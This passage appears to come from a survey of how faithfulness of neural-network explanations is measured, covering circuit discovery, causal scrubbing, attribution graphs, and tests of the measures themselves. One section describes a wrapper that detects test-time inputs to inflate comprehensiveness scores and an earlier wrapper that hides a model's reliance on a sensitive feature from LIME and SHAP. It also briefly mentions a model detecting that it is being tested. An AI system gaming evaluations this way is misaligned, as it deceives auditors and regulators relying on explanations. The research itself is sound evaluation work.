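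A circuit may also fit other sentences better than the ones used to find it. In one comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method found a circuit in GPT-2 using sentences that name Mary before John. The circuit scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names reversed. A circuit that describes how the model handles certain sentences should not do worse on them than on others, though this result comes from one method on one small model.

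### Testing what each part does

The tests so far check which parts of a network matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head in the CV screener registers only whether the applicant has five years' experience. If so, a tester should be able to replace the head's activity on one CV with its activity on any other CV that matches on this point, without hurting the screener's performance. For parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, she can use activity from a random CV. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements allowed under the hypothesis at once, working back from the output to the input. If the head also registers the applicant's sex, the replacements scramble that information and the screener's performance should suffer.

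Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test three claims about a small network that checks whether brackets balance. The first claim was about which three heads pass the important information to the output, and the other two were about how those heads compute it. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of the network's performance, and the first and third recovered 84%, but all three together recovered only 72%. The score fell because more specific claims allow more of the network's activations to be replaced, which gives the claims more chances to fail. A vague hypothesis can therefore score higher than a precise one that is closer to the truth.

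Another experiment tested hypotheses about attention heads that continue repeated patterns, such as predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier. A simple hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance, and a revised one recovered 86%. The revision probably describes the network better, but it also let information flow through more paths, so less of the network's activity was scrambled.

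Like normalised simulatability gain, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish features that always occur together, such as women's clubs and women's colleges in the earlier example. A hypothesis can also pass the test even if it overlooks parts of the network that work against the behaviour.

Interchange interventions instead make changes that *should* affect the output in a particular way. Suppose researchers think the screener checks whether the applicant has enough experience and whether she has a relevant degree, and answers "yes" only if both are true. One CV has the degree but too little experience, and another has the experience but no degree, so both get a "no". The researchers take the activity they think represents experience from the second CV and insert it while the screener processes the first. The proposed algorithm now gives a "yes", so the screener should too. Interchange intervention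 accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory behind this test. Under this theory, a good explanation is a faithful simplification of the network's computation. The test does not supply that simplification. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to guess which hypotheses to test, and may miss the real structure if they guess wrong.

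### Several explanations with perfect scores

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or by computing whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

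Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs without error, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. They also tried two candidate algorithms, which both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy and each matched several parts of the network.

Several sufficient circuits are not necessarily a problem, because the network may use all of them, in which case a complete explanation would include them all. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to dismiss, because they are conflicting explanations of the same computation. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that allows people to predict or control the network, or adopting stricter criteria.

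These networks were tiny, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar result for trained language models from three families. It took the neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for an answer, tested every subset of them, and found that more than one subset can be sufficient to produce the answer.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what happens when a company has to file such an explanation with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and traces their effects on the resulting statement. In its functional test, the different circuits were not interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same computation. A company could therefore choose its analysis and defend each step of it, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model allowed a choice among explanations.

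### A shared benchmark

A company has less room to choose its own test if everyone uses the same one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed tasks, fixed replacement inputs and a private test set. The tasks are finding the indirect object, doing simple arithmetic, and answering multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

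For a circuit *C* in a network *N*, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, one correct for the original input and the other for the replacement input, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the whole network.

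Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the parts that help the network do a task, while others want all the parts that affect it, including those that make it worse. The benchmark has a score for each. Let *C*ₖ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share *k* of the connections. Then

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

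The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits' behavior is from the network's, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from ten circuit sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size below 100%, and another's have 0.9. The first method scores better on CPR (1.2 against 0.9), but the second scores better on CMD (0.1 against 0.2). The second is normally the better choice for someone who wants to know why the screener behaves as it does.

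Methods that estimate each part's effect on the output, or that learn which parts to keep, did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects improved results further.

A shared procedure makes methods comparable, but it may not suit every purpose. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, therefore scores each circuit in six ways, including whether it survives different kinds of ablation and how far it outperforms random circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also calls for testing whether a finding holds when the random seed or the wording of the input changes.

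### Learned features and their labels

Circuits made of neurons are hard to describe because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, commonly a sparse autoencoder, to translate the first network's activity into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. MIB's second track uses interchange interventions to test whether methods can locate a concept inside a network. On this track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained on examples of the concept did best.

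A feature also needs a verbal label, which people or language models usually write after reading the texts that activate it most. One way to score a label is to apply a simulatability test to the feature instead of the network's output. A language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the predictions are compared with the feature's real activity.

A label's score depends on the texts used to test it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes a feature that detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Looking only at examples, the researchers had mistaken it for a feature that detects sums ending in 5. Both labels correctly predict activity for 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts activity for 37 + 58. If the test texts contain no sums like 37 + 58, both labels get the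 same score. The researchers could find the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition, but nobody can list every text that a feature for, say, refusing requests might respond to.

Even a label that perfectly predicts a feature's activity describes only when the feature is active. Researchers have to intervene on the feature to learn what it does.

### How closely a replacement matches the original

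Ameisen and colleagues replaced a language model's MLPs with learned features to build a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret. The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts excluded words that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. The features reproduced the MLPs' outputs with an error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

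To explain a single output, the researchers add a correction for the remaining errors and fix the attention patterns at their original values. Because they built the corrected model to match the original exactly on that prompt, the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. They then use the corrected model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output.

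Some of the influence in a graph comes from the corrections, which nobody can interpret. In one example, features supplied 80% of the input to the graph's important nodes, weighted by influence, but only 61% of the influence travelled from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The second figure is lower because one correction anywhere along a path makes that path incomplete. The simplified diagrams that readers see leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

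They did test whether the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in the corrected model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers also typically tried interventions over several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This selection makes the successes less impressive, and Shanklin and colleagues' rule against choosing comparisons by their results would exclude it.

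The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. For example, when asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph attributes the answer mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers have concluded that faithful explanations of large networks are out of reach. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and that he regretted trying. He recommends judging work on a model's internals by how well it performs on practical tasks.

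Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also shifted away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, trying simple methods such as prompting first, and developing complex ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers studied whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested. A simple adjustment to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

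*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that this standard will displace work aimed at understanding models, because studying a model's internals takes extra effort and must compete with methods that ignore them. Projects that improve a score will then survive over projects that explain something. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that people can rarely foresee how a major scientific breakthrough will be useful.

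The practical standard seems right for a developer who wants to stop the CV screener from responding to an applicant's sex. She doesn't need a full account of the mechanism to alter the screener's activity, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in sex, and count how many pairs still get different decisions. But her success would not explain why the original screener rejected a particular applicant. The reply is also right that a method can work for reasons nobody understands, though this does not make the existing faithfulness scores more reliable.

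An explanation sometimes passes a practical test because it is accurate. Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating the other name would confuse the model. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. An auditor who uses a circuit to predict which other words make the screener reject women should therefore compare her predictions with those of a colleague who has only tried different CVs.

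## Testing the faithfulness measures themselves

Every score in the preceding sections comes from a measure that may itself be wrong. Testing a measure requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known, just as testing a thermometer requires a known temperature. Researchers don't have such explanations for ordinary networks, so they have created special cases in which they know, or can be fairly confident, which of two explanations is more faithful.

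### Real attributions against random ones

Measures can disagree even about a single sentence. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four attributions for a film review that read "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution came first on one measure and last on another. To decide which measures to trust, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a measure *F* gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

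D(*F*) = P(*u* ≻*F* *v* | *u* ≻ *v*).

Here *u* ≻ *v* means *u* is more faithful than *v*, and *u* ≻*F* *v* means *F* scores *u* as more faithful than *v*. A perfect measure has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that ranks each pair at random has a diagnosticity of 0.5.

Estimating this requires pairs of explanations in which one is better than the other. Chan and colleagues used an attribution from LIME, leave-one-out or a gradient method as the better explanation, and made the worse one by giving each word a random score between 0 and 1. The random scores don't depend on the model, so the real attribution should nearly always be more faithful. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two networks, one of them BERT, an early language model.

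| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation between the scores and the output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between the scores and the output as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
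| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best and need few runs. Deleting one word rarely changes the answer, so the measure in the last row usually gives both explanations the same score. A tie counts as a failure, so its 8.1% doesn't mean it is worse than guessing. With recent attribution methods, this measure leaves up to 86% of cases undecided.

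Diagnosticity's weak point is its assumption that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if the assumption fails with probability at most *ε*, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most *ε*. But nobody knows *ε*, and Hooker and colleagues found that several gradient methods did no better than random rankings after retraining. If *ε* were 0.2, even a perfect measure might score only 80%, so a score of 77% could come from an excellent measure or a mediocre one.

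Distinguishing real explanations from random scores is also an easy test. A developer usually has to choose between two real methods, and a measure that passes this test may still rank them in the wrong order. Comprehensiveness may have done well partly because it is similar to LIME and leave-one-out.

Diagnosticity also varies with the set-up. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged only 0.394 and 0.349. "Soft" versions, which account for the sizes of the attribution scores, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The results differed more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a measure's diagnosticity of 75% on film reviews is a poor guide to how it would do on CVs.

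### Planted shortcuts

Testers can be more certain of the right explanation if they train the model to rely on a feature they chose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They copied texts from a dataset, inserted a made-up token such as "#0" or "#1" at a random position in each copy, and set the copy's label to match the token. They then trained a model on the original texts plus these copies, which made the dataset 20% larger. For a text that contains a planted token, the right explanation should rank that token as most important.

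Two checks tested whether the models had ignored the token, using a test set in which every text contained one. The models trained with the token classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Models of the same design trained only on the original data got 50% right, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

They also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, a token decided the label only if another token was present. In the other, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each attribution method ranked at the top, as a range over three datasets. The gradient for each word is a vector, which one can reduce to a single score by taking its length or the mean of its entries.

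| Attribution method | Recurrent network, one token | Recurrent network, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |

Gradient times input was perfect at finding single planted tokens on the recurrent network but poor on BERT. The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT when each token's score was the length of its gradient vector, but not when it was the mean of the vector's entries. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study that used the mean found planted single words only 12% to 13% of the time. A claim that "the gradient" is faithful or unfaithful is therefore incomplete without the model and the method used to turn the gradient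 into a score.

A tester could use the models from this experiment to test a faithfulness measure as well as attribution methods. The tester would score two explanations of the same text, one with the planted token at the top and one with it near the bottom, and see whether the measure rates the first as more faithful. This is a better test than a comparison with random scores because the checks show that the token decides the answer. The tester still knows only part of the right explanation, because the checks don't show how the other words should rank.

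### Networks that follow a known rule

Building the whole model gives even more certainty. Chan and colleagues suggest using linear regression in future tests, because its weights provide a faithful explanation. Edin and colleagues ran this kind of test with two linear models, and Miller and colleagues did so with tiny networks. Bastings and colleagues object that findings from fully synthetic data or specially built networks may not hold for real data, so they mixed planted examples with ordinary ones.

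Knowing a model's rule also doesn't always settle which explanation is right. The three-word screener's rule fits on one line, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour different words. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give an even simpler case in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024). A model predicts *Y* from two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The second feature is unrelated to *Y* but distorts the first, so that *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the distortion and gives *Y* exactly.

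Suppose an employer measures applicants' ability with exams of varying difficulty. An applicant with an ability of 70 takes an exam with a difficulty of 10 and scores 60. A screening model adds the difficulty back to the score and outputs 70. Deleting the difficulty from the model's input lowers the output to 60, so a removal test favours explanations that assign importance to the difficulty. But if the applicant had taken an easier exam, with a difficulty of 4, she would have scored 66 and the output would still have been 70.

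Haufe and colleagues call a feature like the difficulty a suppressor variable. They report that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors, and that removal tests, including ROAR, encourage this. They consider assigning importance to a suppressor a failure, because a reader may conclude that the suppressor is associated with what the model predicts.

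Calling this a failure of faithfulness, as defined here, seems too strong. The screener uses the difficulty, so an explanation that left it out would misdescribe the calculation. But the example shows how easily people can misread a faithful attribution. If the employer's test underrates women by five points and the screener adds five points for women, the applicant's sex will get a high importance score. An auditor might take this as evidence of discrimination against women, when the screener is correcting for a flaw in the test.

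Whether the output depends on the difficulty has two answers, depending on whether the test score is held fixed when the difficulty changes. Someone has to choose between them before anyone can write an answer key for a measure. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues therefore call on researchers to define the problem formally before designing a method to solve it, in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), the version of this argument published in April 2026. The earlier version criticizes the field for often designing the method first. LIME's creators, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance.

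This is close to Madsen and colleagues' demand for a measurable definition. The main difference is that Haufe and colleagues also want the definition to account for how the features are related in the data. Such a definition would have prevented the misreading of the five-point correction, but it requires knowledge that an auditor with access only to the model may not have.

### Editing what a model knows

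Random scores work reasonably well as an unfaithful attribution, but an unfaithful explanation in words has to make sense, so it can't be random. Zaman and Srivastava therefore create two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one copy of the CV screener is told that the post requires a driving licence, and another that it requires a law degree. The applicant has neither, so both copies answer "no". The explanation "she has no driving licence" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, although it sounds equally sensible for both.

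A measure then scores both explanations on the same copy. Let *M* be that copy, *e* the explanation that matches its edit, *e′* the explanation that matches the other copy's edit, and *Z* the set of such pairs. The diagnosticity of the measure *F* is

D(*F*) = (1/|*Z*|) Σ **1**[*F*(*e*; *M*) > *F*(*e′*; *M*)],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks.

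| Task | Example question | Shared answer | The two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | No | She is a researcher, or she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | France | Paris is its capital, or just a city there |
| Counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | 2 | Grape and kiwifruit, or countertop and kiwifruit |
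| Multi-step reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Yes | Genghis Khan had seven children, or he had eleven |

In the main experiments, they "edited" a model by putting the new fact in its prompt without changing its weights. They also constructed the explanations instead of using the model's own, which often failed to mention the edit.

They tested seven measures on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The inserted-word test and simulatability apply to explanations written after the answer, Lanham and colleagues' four changes apply to the chain of thought, and CC-SHAP applies to both. Each table cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma, and chance is 0.50.

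| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, text after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Inserted words | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
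| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Rewording it | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No measure significantly beat chance on every task and model. Rewording was the most dependable, but it significantly beat chance in only five of its eight measurements, and never by much. Replacing the reasoning with filler scored 0.824 on Qwen and 0.280 on Gemma on the same task, so testing it only on Qwen would have been badly misleading about Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cut-off reasoning may be out of distribution for a model, and the same could be true of filler.

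On multi-step reasoning, no measure was significantly better than chance. But that task has only 200 questions, so a measure that was right 55% of the time would often not reach significance.

### How far to trust the edited-model results

The scores near zero come mostly from ties. A measure gets credit only when it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher. The inserted-word test returns a yes or a no, and if the inserted word doesn't change the answer, both explanations pass, so they tie. Suppose a yes-or-no measure separates the explanations in 2% of pairs and is right each time it does. Its diagnosticity would be 0.02, but if ties earned half a point, it would be 0.51. Therefore, 0.50 is the wrong chance level for measures that often tie.

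Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and graded versions of the four measures that alter the chain of thought. The graded versions record how far the probability of the answer moves, so they rarely produce ties. On fact-checking with Qwen, the measure that replaces the reasoning with filler scored 0.008 in its yes-or-no version and 0.824 in its graded version, and the measure that rewords the reasoning scored 0.278 and 0.561. They conclude that graded measures are more diagnostic. This is fair in that a measure that gives every explanation the same score can't help anyone choose between them, but the size of the improvement comes mainly from how the formula treats ties.

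The answer key may also be wrong if the edits don't work. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogy task. They think this is probably because the edits conflict with widely known facts. For example, a model may still treat Paris as the capital of France just after reading that it no longer is. CC-SHAP's scores on the analogy task, 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen, are therefore hard to interpret.

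Even where the edits passed this check, a model may assign a high probability to an explanation just because it repeats words from the prompt. The answers are more informative on fact-checking. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, the original model should answer "yes" and both edited models "no", so a "no" suggests that the edit had an effect. On the other three tasks, the answer is the same with or without the edit. For example, a model could ignore the claim that a countertop is a fruit, count the grape and the kiwifruit, and still answer 2.

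Changing Qwen's weights with an editing method called MEMIT, instead of changing the prompt, lowered the fact-checking score for filler from 0.824 to 0.459 and the score for cutting the reasoning short from 0.752 to 0.484. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores on this task and conclude that the choice of editing method doesn't change the results significantly. But the correlation depends on simulatability and the inserted-word test, which score close to zero under both methods. Among the other six scores it is about −0.4, so the two editing methods give different answers about which of the better measures is best.

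These problems make the experiment weak evidence that the measures are useless. It is stronger evidence that they are unproven, because none passed consistently on simple cases designed to have a clear answer. It also shows that anyone who wants to use a measure on a new model should first test it on that model.

### Reliability across repetitions and settings

A tester can learn something about a measure without an answer key by repeating the measurement or comparing it with another measure. Psychologists expect a questionnaire to give similar results on similar occasions and two questionnaires about the same trait to agree. For heat maps, testers can check whether a measure ranks explanation methods in much the same order across sets of images, and whether two measures of faithfulness give similar rankings. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability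 tests from psychometrics in 2020 and found that the measures for heat maps do not all measure the same notion of fidelity.

MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether a measure's scores stay stable under small, harmless disturbances and change under severe ones. A good measure needs both properties, since one that always returned 0.7 would be stable but useless. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* ran the second kind of check on its own measure. It deliberately degraded explanations by withholding some of the input from the model that wrote them, and reports that the measure's scores changed as a result.

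Model size can also change the results. Zaman and Srivastava tested rewording on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, rewording's diagnosticity rose on the counting task, from 0.741 to 0.847 to 0.936, but fell on the analogy task, from 0.711 to 0.582 to 0.396. The failed edits may explain part of the fall, but a developer couldn't have predicted either trend from the smallest model's results.

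Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, call current evaluation fragmented and hard to calibrate. They propose a single measure to replace the many task-specific ones, and have applied it to methods ranging from linear approximations to sparse autoencoders, on text, images and tables. A single measure would leave companies less choice of how to evaluate their explanations, but it is hard to see how one number could test explanations that involve different kinds of claim.

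A measure can also be repeatable without measuring faithfulness. Scoring explanations by their length, for example, would give the same result every time. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that knowing how reliably a measure captures some requirement doesn't show that the requirement is the right one.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A measure may stop being useful once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how easily this can happen with comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

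Their trick works because a text with words missing looks different from a complete one. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a complete text, only the words an explanation had selected, or the text without those words. They then wrapped the original model in a program that used the detector. For a complete text, the program returned the model's own output. For the selected words alone, it returned full confidence in the original answer, and for the text without those words, it returned no confidence in that answer. On complete film reviews, the wrapped model had the same F1 score as the original (92.4%) and the same explanations, which used the top 10% of words.

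| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored far higher with the wrapper than LIME's words did without it. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's two scores added up to the highest possible total. Sufficiency improved less on the film reviews because the original model already averaged 85.8% confidence when it saw only the selected words.

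The scores are still accurate in a narrow sense, since the wrapped model does lose confidence when the selected words are missing. But real CVs don't have a tenth of their words deleted, so the score describes behaviour that occurs only during the test. If a regulator required a minimum comprehensiveness, a company could use such a wrapper to meet it without improving its explanations. Hsia and colleagues note that Slack and colleagues had already used a similar wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, so a company could manipulate both the explanation and its score.

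Training with random masks, as Madsen and colleagues do, removes this problem when it is unintentional. It probably won't prevent deliberate cheating, because masks based on an explanation still differ from random ones. The paired-CV test is safer because its CVs are complete and hard to distinguish from real applications.

Hsia and colleagues also used simple codes to get the best possible score from EVAL-X, Jethani and co-authors' separate predictor for detecting explanations that encode the answer. An explainer given the answer "no" could select any word in the CV that is typical of rejected applicants. EVAL-X would correctly predict "no" from that word, even if the screener had not used it. EVAL-X can detect codes made of meaningless words but not codes made of words that are informative about the label.

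### Do results on planted cases carry over?

Planted cases are easier for a removal test than ordinary ones, because a planted token decides the answer by itself and deleting it should have a large effect. An ordinary CV screener may combine dozens of weak cues that can substitute for each other, as the two mentions of "women's" did. A measure could therefore succeed on every planted token and still miss both mentions.

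Bastings and colleagues found that gradient times input identified every planted token on the recurrent network, but on long film reviews it identified only 35% of the tokens when one of them mattered only when another was present. Gradient times input is an attribution method, but there is no reason to expect faithfulness measures to generalise better, and the filler test's results on Qwen and Gemma suggest that they don't.

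A tester therefore learns more when a measure fails on a planted case than when it succeeds. If the measure can't identify the right explanation when the answer has one obvious reason, there is little cause to trust it when the answer has many. This doesn't hold if the planting itself failed, so Bastings and colleagues' two checks matter as much as the score.

The most relevant test for the CV screener would use a copy of it. An auditor who could retrain the copy could add rejected CVs that mention an invented club to its training data, then confirm that mentioning the club now leads to rejection. She could then add harder cases, such as two interchangeable clubs, or one that counts only against applicants with little experience. If, in nearly all of these cases, a measure gave better scores to explanations that named the clubs than to those that didn't, she would have some grounds for using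 it to look for a similar bias in the original screener.

She would still be relying on the copy to work like the original. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, planting the tokens lowered average accuracy on the unmodified texts by at most 0.6 percentage points. The models therefore still did their original task well, but they may have done it differently.
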